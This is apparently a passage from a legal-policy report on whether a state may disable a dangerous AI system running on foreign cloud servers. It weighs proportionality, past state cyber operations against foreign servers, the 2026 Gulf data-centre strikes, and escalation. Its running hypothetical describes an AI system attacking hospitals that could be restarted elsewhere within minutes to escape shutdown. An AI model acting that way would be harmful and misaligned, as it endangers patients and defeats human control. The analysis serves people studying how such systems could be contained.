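The 40 servers running the AI system share a building with 9,960 that do other work, so an operation by State A could harm other users even if it knows exactly where the 40 are. The rules on countermeasures, necessity, self-defence and armed conflict each limit that harm. Lawyers tend to call all these limits "proportionality", but each involves a different comparison, so an operation can pass one test and fail another.

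### How cloud customers share machines

Cloud companies often put several customers on one computer. Software called a hypervisor divides a physical server into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. A bakery's website and a law firm's email may run on the same server without either customer knowing. The provider's storage software cuts files into pieces and keeps copies on several drives, so each customer's data is spread over many drives that also hold other customers' data. All customers in the data centre also depend on the same power, cooling and network equipment, and on the control software that starts, stops and moves the virtual machines.

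An AI system probably shares less hardware with other customers than a website does, because customers who run large models often rent whole servers with specialised chips. The model's weights may still be in shared storage. State A could delete them through the renter's account without affecting other customers, but wiping the physical drives would destroy those customers' data too. US operators faced a similar problem when they targeted Islamic State files stored beside civilian data.

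Disabling the 40 servers affects only the AI system if no other users share them. Otherwise, it stops every virtual machine on them, including other users'. The operation may also fail, because control software can restart a stopped virtual machine on another server, and the AI system might be running again within minutes.

Neither taking the data centre offline nor striking it physically can be limited to one customer. State A could instead take over the control software and stop only the targeted machines with one command, but that software controls the whole building, so a mistake could shut all of it down.

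A 2021 fire at the French company OVHcloud's data centre in Strasbourg gives some idea of the possible scale of harm. It knocked out over 3.6 million web pages, according to Moffet and Travers in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*.

### What each plea compares

Article 51 of the ILC Articles requires a countermeasure to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights in question. Under the ILC's commentary, the position of other affected states may also count.

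In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, Czechoslovakia responded to Hungary's withdrawal from the dam project by diverting 80 to 90 percent of the water from a shared stretch of the Danube. The Court found this disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share. It didn't say what percentage would have been acceptable, so a ratio of 249 to 1 doesn't by itself determine whether the harm is proportionate.

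State A's injury is less clear, because State B's only wrong was failing to stop the attack on the hospitals after a warning. If the AI system disrupted the hospitals for three days before the warning and one day after it, State A should probably count only the last day and any harm still to come. A response proportionate to the whole attack might be excessive for State B's share of it.

Necessity cannot justify seriously impairing others' essential interests, but it can allow considerable harm below that limit. A thousand online shops could lose a day's sales without serious harm to any state's essential interests. State A would still have to use the least harmful method that would work.

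Self-defence allows State A to use only as much force as it needs to end the attack. The response doesn't have to match the damage State A has suffered. But O'Meara adds that the defensive operation as a whole must not do excessive harm to civilians and other states. State A would therefore have to add up the effects of five successive shutdowns.

O'Meara thinks that if State A can't estimate how far the harm will spread, it may be unable to comply with the law, in which case it is not allowed to use that method. This is a serious obstacle in a building with 300 customers, because even the cloud company may not know what they all run.

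The law of armed conflict applies only once there is an armed conflict. It forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A strike in self-defence has to meet this test as well as the previous one.

State A couldn't avoid these rules by saying that it was fighting a program rather than State B. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that an international armed conflict begins when one state engages in hostilities with another. Firing a missile at State B's data centre without State B's consent would very probably start one.

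### The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. They "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting. Moffet and Travers report that US and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March.

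About 60 Amazon services in the region went down, 404 Media reported in *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The disruption affected banks, payment services, food delivery, transport and logistics, according to Buzatu's *Bombing Clouds* (2026).

Amazon designs its network to survive the loss of a building. Chan (2026) explains in *Iran's revenge* that Amazon divides each region into at least three zones, physically separate but within 100 kilometres of each other. When one data centre fails, others in the same zone can usually take over its work. If several fail at once, the rest may not have enough capacity. In the Emirates, customers reported outages in two zones.

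Some of the damage was permanent. In September, Amazon said it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Most customers had already resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy.

The March strikes may not have caused all the losses in Bahrain. In July, Iran said it had destroyed Amazon's main data hub there with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims* (2026) reported that satellite images supported Iran's latest claims.

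### When is a data centre a military objective?

Before weighing civilian harm, an attacker must establish that the target is a military objective. The target's nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage at the time.

Iranian state television said the strikes were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Just Security points out that an attacker must establish that role before striking. The particular building must serve military operations or be about to, so Amazon's contracts with the US military are not enough to make it a lawful target. There is no public evidence that these buildings met that condition. The United States also generally requires its cloud contractors to keep military data in the United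 States or on its bases.

Just Security does not say whether the strikes were lawful, because too little is known about how armed forces used the sites. Moffet and Travers think the strikes were probably war crimes. They add that the strikes could have been indiscriminate even if the US military was using the data centres, because a drone can't single out the military servers.

Their conclusion goes further than the public evidence, since nobody outside Iran's government knows what intelligence it had. But an attacker in doubt must treat a building as civilian, and Iran has published nothing that would remove the doubt. Its motives may not help its case either. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the strikes as fitting an Iranian effort to harm the economies and reputations of America's Gulf allies, and that kind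 of harm is not a military advantage.

The lawyers also disagree about how to count the civilian part of a building that serves both soldiers and civilians, once the whole building has become a military objective. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept (2026) that on the dominant view, this can happen when the building makes an effective contribution to military action.

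If an attacker can't hit the military part of a data centre alone, the United States and Israel don't count damage to the civilian part separately, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) does. For example, if an army were using 40 of 10,000 servers, the ICRC would give great weight to the destruction of the other 9,960, while the United States and Israel would give it none. On both views, the attacker must count people in the building and foreseeable deaths elsewhere, such as those of patients whose hospital loses its systems.

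The ICRC's view makes more sense for data centres. A building with 40 military servers would otherwise lose as much protection as one with 10,000, and its civilian customers usually cannot know that the army has servers there.

Backups make a strike harder to justify. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, says an attacker should ignore backups when assessing whether a strike offers a military advantage. Just Security agrees that a strike can still offer a definite advantage when copies exist elsewhere, but says the copies reduce the advantage to be weighed against civilian harm. The same reasoning would count against State A if copies of the AI system were running in other countries.

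The data centre would probably remain a civilian object unless an armed group or State B's forces were using the AI system against State A. No army is using the 40 servers, and attacking hospitals is not military action merely because it does a lot of damage. State A could argue that an AI system able to carry out an armed attack must also be capable of military action, but that argument relies on two new readings of the law, one of which depends on the other. If it fails, the strike is unlawful even if it harms no other customer.

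### Does lost data count as harm?

The law of armed conflict protects civilian "objects", and governments disagree about whether data counts as one. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026) reports that 32 of the national positions on cyberspace published by the end of 2025 covered armed conflict. It divides the positions on data into two broad groups, though some states want to study the question further.

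On the restrictive reading, a cyber operation is an "attack" only if it causes physical harm, and data is generally not an object. On the expansive reading, loss of functionality is enough, and essential civilian data has legal protection. Biggio and Kastelic find that the difference matters most when an operation deletes data or stops a system without causing physical damage.

Suppose State A, already in an armed conflict with State B, cuts the data centre's network connections for 12 hours and nobody is hurt. Under the restrictive reading, this isn't an attack, so the ban on excessive harm doesn't apply. Under the expansive reading, it is an attack on 9,960 civilian servers. If State A instead destroyed the building, the loss of those servers would count as civilian harm under both readings. The loss of the records on them would also count under the expansive reading, but might not under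 the restrictive one.

The losses in Bahrain are a good argument for the expansive reading, because Amazon can replace its servers but not any records that customers kept only on them. Inconvenience doesn't count on either reading, so a few hours without online banking would not weigh much.

This dispute matters less for the other three tests, which don't depend on the word "object". If State B's hospitals lose their patient records, State A has seriously impaired an essential interest whether or not the records count as objects.

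### Three possible customer lists

Deleting the AI system's files through the renter's account harms no other customer, so it should pass all four tests. Disabling the 40 servers should usually pass the first three if nobody else is using them. In an armed conflict, though, ruining the firmware would raise the question of whether the servers were a military objective.

The tests lead to different results when State A takes the data centre offline. Suppose State A cuts the power for 12 hours because its operators can't reach the 40 servers individually. State B has ignored a warning, and the AI system is preventing State A's hospitals from treating emergency patients. The table compares three possibilities for who else is in the building, assuming that State A meets the other conditions of each plea. The last column also assumes an armed conflict in which the building is a military objective,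 and uses the ICRC's way of counting civilian harm.

| Other users | Countermeasure | Necessity | Self-defence | Law of armed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shops and games | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| State B's hospitals | Very probably not allowed | Not allowed if care is seriously disrupted | Depends on the harm on both sides | Depends on the harm and the military advantage |
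| A third state's only copy of its tax records | No excuse towards that state | Probably not allowed | Counts against State A | Disputed if only data is lost |

The second row is the most uncomfortable case. Suppose State A expects 30 of its patients to die overnight if it does nothing, and two patients in State B to die if it cuts the power. Necessity doesn't justify the operation if the outage seriously disrupts State B's hospitals, even if fewer people would die overall. A countermeasure must not violate the fundamental rights of State B's patients. Self-defence could allow the operation, because the test is how much force State A needs and whether the total harm is excessive.

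Self-defence, the plea for using force, tolerates more harm to bystanders than the plea for peaceful measures because it requires an armed attack, which is a much higher threshold. Existing law probably doesn't treat a program acting alone as an attacker, so State A would have trouble meeting that threshold and is least likely to be able to use self-defence, which has the most permissive test.

In the third row, the result depends on whether the records survive, and State A can't assume that everyone has a backup. Cutting the network connections is better than cutting the power because it is less likely to cause permanent loss. If cutting the connections would still stop State B's hospitals from working, State A should look for another way to protect its own hospitals.

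State A might not know which row applies. Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept that cloud infrastructure is often opaque "even to providers themselves". The company could at least give State A a list of its customers, and if a hospital or ministry is on it, that should be enough for State A to assume that the harm would be serious.

### Foreign governments in the building

Some of the data centre's 300 customers may be foreign governments. If an outage interferes with their functions, State B's breach of due diligence doesn't excuse State A's conduct towards them. Necessity excuses it only if State A hasn't seriously impaired their essential interests. Even a valid claim of self-defence doesn't automatically excuse harm to third states, because the International Law Commission left that question open.

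Some governments keep important data abroad. Estonia agreed with Luxembourg in 2017 to store copies of government data in a "data embassy" there, so that the Estonian state could keep working if it lost its computers at home. Luxembourg treats the premises as inviolable, so its officials may not enter without Estonia's permission. This protection comes mainly from the agreement between the two countries, which doesn't bind anyone else, because the data embassy is not an ordinary diplomatic mission.

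If State A shut down a building that housed such a data embassy, the owner of the data could not accuse State A of breaching an agreement that State A had never joined. The owner could still claim that State A had interfered with its governmental functions. The claim would be strong if the outage stopped the owner from paying pensions or registering births, but weak if the servers held only spare copies and its systems at home still worked.

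Sovereign immunity gives foreign governments limited protection. It mainly shields a state and its property from other states' courts, including orders to seize property that serves government purposes. A court in State A therefore couldn't simply authorise its police to confiscate a foreign tax authority's server. It is less clear whether the same immunity protects government data on a private company's machine. The Tallinn Manual applies sovereign immunity to computers aboard platforms such as warships, which have little in common with a rented rack in a commercial building.

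An embassy's files have stronger protection. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations makes a mission's archives inviolable "wherever they may be", which should cover files in a rented cloud account. State A's operators would have to avoid opening or deleting these files while searching shared storage for the AI system's weights.

Private customers may have trouble getting compensation for damage caused by an act of war. Tech Policy Press compares the 2026 Gulf strikes with the Cuba Submarine Telegraph case, in which a tribunal rejected a claim over telegraph cables that American forces had cut during the 1898 war with Spain. The cable company's concessions required it to carry official Spanish messages. On this precedent, companies' claims against the states that carried out the strikes are very unlikely to succeed.

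The precedent would help State A much less, because it concerned a lawful act of war against a company that served the enemy government. Most of the 300 customers have no connection with the AI system or with any war. If State A's operation was unlawful, the customers' governments could claim reparation for any breach of obligations that State A owed to those governments.

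## What have states done to servers abroad, and how have they justified it?

Since 2016, governments have deleted files and disabled servers in other countries several times, usually to stop terrorists or criminals. They have said very little about why international law allowed it. Most of the legal grounds they give come from their domestic law, which can't make an operation lawful towards the host state. The host states have said even less, and lawyers disagree about what their silence means.

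### Islamic State files on allied servers

In November 2016, US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, began deleting Islamic State propaganda from servers outside the war zones of Iraq and Syria. CCDCOE's *Operation Glowing Symphony (2016)* dates the operation's authorisation to 8 November. The operators used administrators' passwords to enter the group's accounts with hosting services, some of which were in allied countries. They deleted material such as battlefield videos and locked the group's propagandists out.

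The US government argued for weeks over whether to tell those countries. According to *U.S. military cyber operation to attack ISIS last year sparked heated debate* (Nakashima, 2017), the Pentagon had listed about 35 countries that might host the material. The heads of the CIA, the State Department and the FBI wanted to give notice, especially to allies, to preserve relations with them. The Pentagon answered that it already had authority to counter terrorists' use of the internet, that the operation would have no harmful side effects and that a warning could leak. Germany was a major point of dispute. The United States eventually notified about 15 countries and acted in only five or six.

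A host that heard about the plan and helped with it may have consented through its conduct, but a host that was only notified probably hadn't, because notice is not a request for permission. No host government seems to have protested publicly.

The authority the Pentagon relied on came from the US government itself, so it could settle only whether Cyber Command needed further approval in Washington. A possible international justification came two days after the authorisation, when Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, said in a speech that remote operations on foreign computers are not unlawful in themselves. The United States repeated this view in 2021.

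In the same year as Egan's speech, Schmitt and Watts argued for a stricter rule, that a state violates the host state's sovereignty if it enters a system without authorisation and alters or destroys data. They admitted that this was a broad reading of sovereignty. On their view, the United States needed consent or some other justification in each country where it deleted files.

Necessity would have been a difficult plea, because it is hard to show that a propaganda video creates a grave and imminent peril. The operation's results would also have weakened the plea. Nakashima reports that US intelligence officers concluded after about a month that the effect was short-lived at best, since the group restored its content or moved it to new servers. But the military counted temporary disruption as success, and the National Security Archive (2018), which published declassified records of the operation,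 thought the strategy might be partly working.

Britain was involved too. Cox, a journalist at Motherboard, obtained a memo showing that Cyber Command had asked GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, for help. GCHQ's director said publicly in April 2018 that the agency had run its own cyber campaign against the Islamic State. The following month, Britain's attorney general gave the first of the speeches rejecting a separate rule of sovereignty in cyberspace. The timing doesn't prove a connection, but Britain's own campaign would have been harder to defend under the strict view.

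### Russia's Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans on social media. According to press reports that Yamaguchi cites, US Cyber Command took it offline on the day of the November 2018 midterm elections and during the vote count. President Trump confirmed in 2020 that he had authorised the operation.

Asking the host for permission would have made little sense, because the United States blamed the Russian government for the election interference. Harada (2025), in a study for Japan's defence ministry, identifies the likely basis in American law as a defence act passed a few months before the vote. The act lets Cyber Command take "appropriate and proportional" action in foreign cyberspace against an ongoing campaign of attacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran, and it expressly covers attempts to influence elections.

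The United States has not published an international legal justification. It could have called the operation a countermeasure against Russian intervention in its elections, but it would then have had to show that the company's conduct was attributable to Russia or accuse Russia of failing to stop the company. The second argument would have been awkward because it relies on a duty of due diligence, which the United States doubts is binding.

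A Russian news site linked to the company confirmed the attack but called it a failure. It also said the attackers had wiped rented servers in Sweden and Estonia. If that is true, the operation affected two friendly countries that had done nothing wrong, and justifying it as a countermeasure against Russia would not have excused its effects on them. Neither country seems to have complained publicly.

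### Cleaning other people's computers

In the summer of 2019, French police took over a server in France that criminals were using to control Retadup, malware that had infected computers in more than 100 countries. When an infected computer contacted the server for instructions, the police server sent a reply that made the malware delete itself. The operation, which a French prosecutor had approved, cleaned over 850,000 computers, most of them in Latin America. There is no public record that France asked the other countries for permission, or that any of them objected.

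Less than two weeks after the operation became public, the French defence ministry published its strict view of sovereignty, which treats digital effects as breaches, as well as break-ins. By that standard, France had just breached the sovereignty of many other states. It could answer that the foreign computers had contacted a French server first, so its police never left their own network. That defence is reasonable if a breach requires unauthorised access, but not if effects alone are enough.

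The distinction could still be useful to State A. If the AI system regularly collects instructions from a server in State A, State A's police could seize that server and use it to send the system a command to stop. They would cause an effect in State B without breaking into anything there.

The FBI was more careful with the KV Botnet, a network of hijacked home and small-office routers that Chinese hackers were using to hide their attacks. According to Yamaguchi, the FBI had a warrant from a judge and deleted the malware only from routers inside the United States. It had tested its commands on the affected types of router to avoid damaging other files, and owners could undo the protection against reinfection by restarting the device. The FBI also arranged for internet providers to tell the owners.

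The FBI may have left the foreign routers alone because an American warrant has no legal effect abroad, which is a simpler explanation than a belief that international law protected them. The reason matters because the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, said in the *Lotus* case (1927) that states' failure to act supports a rule of custom only if they felt legally obliged not to act. Yamaguchi's account also suggests that, to pick out the American routers, the FBI first used the botnet to collect addresses from infected routers worldwide. Even that query could be a breach on the African Union's view.

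In June 2026, Dutch police announced that they had removed malware and backdoors from infected websites and informed the owners, as part of an operation that cleaned almost 15,000 sites. Some of those sites may well have been on foreign servers, since website owners often rent server space abroad.

### Australia and ZServers

ZServers, a Russian company, rented servers to criminals and promised to ignore police requests. In 2022, a hacker stole data on nearly 10 million customers of the Australian health insurer Medibank, and Australia's signals intelligence agency traced the data to ZServers' machines. ITPro's *The Zservers takedown is another big win for law enforcement* cites an Australian television report that the agency then cut ZServers off from its own servers. The agency's head, Abigail Bradshaw, said it had deleted about 250 terabytes of stolen data while targeting several such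 companies with British and American partners.

The Australian government has since acknowledged the operation, without naming the company. In a foreword to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2024–2025* (2025), the defence minister wrote that sanctions imposed on a Russian business in February 2025 were "preceded and enabled by" offensive cyber activity against the infrastructure that held the data. He did not cite a basis in international law or name the state where the infrastructure was located. The directorate's *ASD Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) cites an Australian statute that makes disrupting cybercrime abroad one of the agency's functions.

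At least some of the servers were in the European Union. Bradshaw told Powell in *ASD leads global strike on cyber crooks* that they were in Europe. Warminsky reports in *Dutch police say they took down 127 servers* that Dutch police seized 127 of the company's servers from an Amsterdam data centre the day after Australia, Britain and the United States announced their sanctions. The Dutch had been investigating the company for about a year.

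Nobody has said publicly whether Australia's operators entered the Amsterdam servers, or whether the Dutch government knew. If it knew and agreed, Australia could rely on its consent. If it didn't, Australia may have deleted data, and possibly evidence, in a country whose police were already preparing to seize the machines. Australia would then have struggled to show that the Netherlands had neglected its duty or that a remote operation was the only option.

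Other recent cases make that last argument harder for any state that acts alone, because they show that host states can themselves seize or disrupt servers. In May 2026, Dutch investigators searched two data centres and seized more than 800 servers in a single investigation, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported. In 2025, 19 countries took part in an operation that disrupted over 100 servers belonging to a pro-Russian hacker group, according to CSIS's *How a Cyber Alliance Took Down Russian Cybercrime*. State A could still argue that cooperation would be too slow if, for example, a hospital needed its systems back that night and an investigation would take a year.

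### A Russian hosting company in wartime

The operation that did the most damage to a commercial host took place during a war. In August 2025, a source in Ukrainian intelligence described an attack on Filanco, a Russian group that provides internet and hosting services to more than 20,000 clients. According to the source, cited in Euromaidan Press' *HRU reportedly attacks major Russian provider of services to security services* (2025), the attackers disabled 600 virtual machines and 24 hypervisors, destroyed 800 terabytes of data and put 11 physical servers out of action. The clients included Russian security agencies as well as telephone companies and a television service.

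Ukraine is defending itself against an invasion, so it doesn't need Russia's consent or a plea of necessity. The operation's legality would depend on the law of armed conflict, in particular on whether the company was a military objective and how much harm its civilian clients suffered. An anonymous source's account also isn't an official statement of Ukraine's legal position.

### Does silence mean that states accept these operations?

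In 2018, the International Law Commission adopted conclusions on how to identify customary international law. Under Conclusion 10, a state's failure to react to a practice over time may show that it accepts the practice as law, but only if it was "in a position to react" and the circumstances called for a reaction. The Commission explained that the state must have known about the practice, or the practice must have been so public that one can assume the state knew. The circumstances usually call for a reaction when the practice harms the silent state's rights or interests.

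In the *Fisheries* case (1951), the International Court of Justice counted Britain's silence about Norway's fishing limits against it. Norway had set the limits by public decree, and Britain, a naval power with fishing interests in the area, didn't contest the system for more than sixty years. By contrast, the Commission found it hard to see how conduct that a state keeps confidential could help to form custom before someone reveals it.

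Some American lawyers nevertheless read states' silence about cyber operations as tolerance. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, argued in 2020 that because many governments had said nothing about countless known intrusions into foreign networks, one can't conclude that states agree on a ban covering all such operations. Goldsmith and Loomis, in *"Defend Forward" and Sovereignty*, also doubt that the Tallinn Manual's rules on sovereignty have a plausible basis in custom.

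Ney's argument depends on whether a ban on entering foreign networks needs its own state practice. If it does, states' silence is a good reason to doubt that the ban exists. But most governments with published views assume that the ordinary rule about territory already covers servers. If they are right, silence would have to establish an exception to that rule, which is much harder because the silent states would have to believe that other states have a right to enter.

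France's Retadup operation is the best evidence that states tolerate this kind of action. It was public and affected computers in more than 100 countries, none of which seems to have complained. But the operation removed criminals' malware from their residents' computers, and it is hard to say that this called for a protest. Even if those governments welcomed the help, that doesn't mean they agreed that foreign police may delete anything they choose.

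In the other cases, states may have stayed silent for reasons unrelated to the law. The United States never published the list of countries where it deleted Islamic State files, so some may not have known that servers on their territory were involved. A host that knew and protested would have had to admit that terrorists were using servers on its territory and that foreign operators had got into them unnoticed. A Russian protest would have drawn attention to what the Internet Research Agency was doing. An ally such as Germany could also complain privately, or keep quiet because it wants American intelligence. Some of the silent states may have consented, and consent to one operation does not show whether it would have been lawful without consent.

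Some governments that didn't protest have since stated a view. The African Union rejected unauthorised access outright in 2024, so it would be strange to infer from an African state's silence about one operation that it accepts such access.

Secrecy and embarrassment therefore seem to explain the silence better for most of these operations. Still, the silence suggests that a government is unlikely to face a public protest if it deletes criminals' or terrorists' data and leaves everything else working. That would be useful to State A's diplomats, but it wouldn't give State A much of a legal argument.

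### How close do these cases come to State A's?

| Operation | Most similar action by State A | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Islamic State files | Deleting the AI system's files | The United States was at war with the group |
| Internet Research Agency | Disabling the servers, but only for a few days | The United States blamed the host government |
| Retadup | Deleting the AI system's files | The infected computers contacted a French server |
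| KV Botnet | Deleting the AI system's files | The FBI removed malware only inside the United States |
| ZServers | Deleting files, perhaps disabling servers | The hosting company itself served criminals |
| Filanco | Taking the data centre offline | The attacker and the host state were at war |

ZServers is the closest peacetime case to State A's. Australia acted against private wrongdoers on commercial servers abroad, apparently without claiming that the host state was responsible for them. State A has a stronger reason to act, since its patients are in danger now, while the Medibank data had already been stolen. However, a mistake in State B's data centre could do far more harm, because ZServers advertised to criminals and had few innocent customers.

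These cases provide some precedent for State A if it only deletes the AI system's files. They provide much less if it ruins the firmware of the 40 servers, and none of the peacetime operations took an ordinary commercial data centre offline. The only case that comes close to that is Filanco, where the attacker was fighting a war.

Similar operations by other governments do not necessarily set a legal precedent. Most of these governments acted in secret or cited only their own laws, so other states had no claim under international law to accept or reject. Yamaguchi suggests that Japan, whose active cyber defence laws now allow similar operations, should explain its reasons, purpose and legal assessment when it acts against a foreign state's agencies. State A could do the same after a deletion in State B. It would have to admit to the operation, but other governments could then respond to a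 specific claim of necessity, and their silence would be stronger evidence that they accepted it.

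## How might the host state read the action, and could it escalate?

State A may be sure that it is only protecting its hospitals, but State B has to work out what happened from 40 failed servers and may never have heard of the AI system. State B's government knows least in the first few hours, and what it believes then partly determines whether the operation ends in a protest or a conflict.

### The first hours in State B

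If State A's operators delete the AI system's files, probably nobody in State B's government will notice. The cloud company will have a record of someone logging in with a valid password and erasing some files, which customers do all the time.

If the operators ruin the firmware instead, the night shift sees 40 machines fail within minutes and has no reason to think the failures will stop there. If the whole data centre goes dark, the staff also have to consider an ordinary power fault while customers, perhaps including a hospital or a ministry, are calling. A missile strike is clearly an attack, but State B may still not know why the attacker chose that building.

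The traces of a remote operation don't show its motive. To delete a program, State A's operators have to break in, look around and take control of the machines. Spies start the same way, and so would a military that wanted to cripple State B's networks before an invasion. A backdoor that State A's operators forget to remove looks just like one left for a later attack.

Deleting the model weights also destroys the best evidence for State A's explanation. State B's investigators can no longer examine the system and may have little more than State A's word that it existed.

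The host state may also blame the wrong country. Wildeford and Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and communication patterns. State A's use of stolen passwords and relays would make the attacker even harder to identify.

### What State B may do in response

State A can call its operation a safety measure, a countermeasure or an act of necessity, but State B doesn't have to accept that description. If State A keeps the operation secret, State B won't have a stated justification to consider.

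State B can disconnect the servers, expel diplomats or complain to the Security Council without proving that State A broke the law. Countermeasures are riskier, because they would be unlawful if State A's plea of necessity was valid.

State B almost certainly can't lawfully use force in response to a deletion that has ended. The danger is that it may honestly believe more is coming. If 40 servers fail during a border crisis, its generals may see the failure as the first step in an invasion and argue that they must act before the next one. They could make the same "last window of opportunity" argument that State A might make about the AI system, but they would also need the same evidence that an attack was imminent.

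### Why data centres are sensitive targets

Governments increasingly treat AI infrastructure and model weights as strategic assets. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so an attack on it may seem more escalatory than the attacker intended.

Armed forces also rely on commercial cloud companies, the only ones that can currently handle data on the scale they need, according to UNIDIR. State A might take a data centre offline to stop one AI system and unknowingly cut off cloud services to part of State B's army. State B's generals would find it hard to believe this was an accident.

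Recent events make a host state more likely to read the action as hostile. A month after its March 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centres, Iran warned that it considered American companies in the Gulf, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, to be military targets. It then threatened to destroy Stargate, a $30 billion data centre in the United Arab Emirates. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) notes that Iran didn't carry out these threats.

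According to the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS suggested such strikes to stop China from building artificial general intelligence first. The OECD's summary is machine-written, so it is weak evidence of what CNAS recommended. But a government that believes foreigners are discussing such strikes will be slower to believe that State A only wanted to protect its hospitals.

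### Nuclear thresholds

Escalation would be most dangerous if the host has nuclear weapons. Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024, translated in the Russia Maritime Studies Institute's *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024), lists conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. One is a strike on vital government or military sites whose disruption would undermine its nuclear forces' response. The Russian word translated as "strike" can mean any action that affects the site, so the condition could include a cyber operation.

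The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Updates Nuclear Doctrine Lowering Threshold for Use of Nuclear Weapons* traces that condition to the 2020 version of the doctrine. The 2024 version lowered the threshold for a nuclear response to a conventional attack. Kacprzyk's *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine* (2024) explains that such an attack previously had to threaten "the very existence of a state", whereas a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus is now enough.

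Disabling 40 rented servers would fall far short of either condition. Shutting down a data centre that also supported Russia's nuclear command might meet one, and foreign operators might not know about that role.

Russia's doctrine also treats aggression by one member of an alliance as aggression by the whole alliance, and aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack. If Russia called State A's operation aggression, it could also treat a nuclear-armed ally that had only supplied the software as an aggressor.

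Starchak (2024) argues in *Is Russia's Nuclear Doctrine Worth the Paper It's Written On?* that Russia's real red lines are visible only on the battlefield. The doctrine makes unpredictability a principle and leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. It is therefore a poor guide to what Russia would do, and this uncertainty is a reason for State A to be more careful.

Like Russia, the United States has such a policy. Wildeford and Delaney read its 2018 nuclear posture review as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

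### Surveys and war games

Most of the experimental evidence comes from surveys of the public, often in the United States. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* asked 2,025 Americans to choose between pairs of scenarios. In an example from Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), intelligence agencies are 70% certain that China attacked the United States in one scenario and 40% certain that the United Kingdom did in the other. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* found less support for retaliation when the attacker's identity was less certain, but respondents were more willing to give the benefit of the doubt to allies than to rivals.

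Another survey experiment, *Responding to uncertainty*, argues that the covertness of an attack affects escalation more than the type of attack or the damage does. Escalation depends on how certain the victim is about who attacked it, and on when it finds out.

These results give State A a reason to stay silent, since State B's public may be less eager to retaliate against an unknown attacker. But if State A is already a rival, State B's public may blame it anyway, without hearing its explanation.

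The method and the number of deaths also matter. Earlier research summarised in *Responding to Uncertainty* found that people are less likely to support retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. A study that The Washington Post covered surveyed about 1,000 people, who often wouldn't endorse digital retaliation even for a cyberattack as damaging as an airstrike.

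Deaths raise public support for retaliation. For *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) showed 2,028 people in several countries television news reports of cyber or conventional terrorist attacks. Their study is one of those that found support for retaliation when a cyberattack killed people. State B's government may therefore face much more pressure to respond if a patient there dies because State A took the data centre offline.

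In an experiment by Leal and Musgrave, described in Inkstick's *Ladder theory part II*, the attacker's reason and the type of target, such as a business, a hospital or the military, mattered less for retaliation than the fact of the attack. This is the least encouraging result for State A, which is relying on its reason to calm State B. But respondents preferred to retaliate by cyber means and supported escalation only under some conditions.

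War games simulate governments' choices more directly. In Intelligence Rising, four teams typically play governments and technology companies racing to build advanced AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that, in the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI".

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes similar exercises. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, which slowed both sides without stopping either. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is limited.

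RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China as a game. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but in the simplest version of the game both sides choose sabotage. Adding the possibility of a pre-emptive strike to the model makes the race less stable.

None of these surveys asked how people would respond if a foreign government disabled a data centre to stop a dangerous AI system. They also polled ordinary Americans, who may not react as a host government's cabinet would. The Gulf strikes don't show how a host state would react in peacetime, because they happened during a war. Researchers could test how officials would react fairly easily, by describing the same hypothetical outage to officials in several countries and telling only half of them that a foreign minister had called to explain it.

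### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some writers want governments to threaten sabotage openly. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed.

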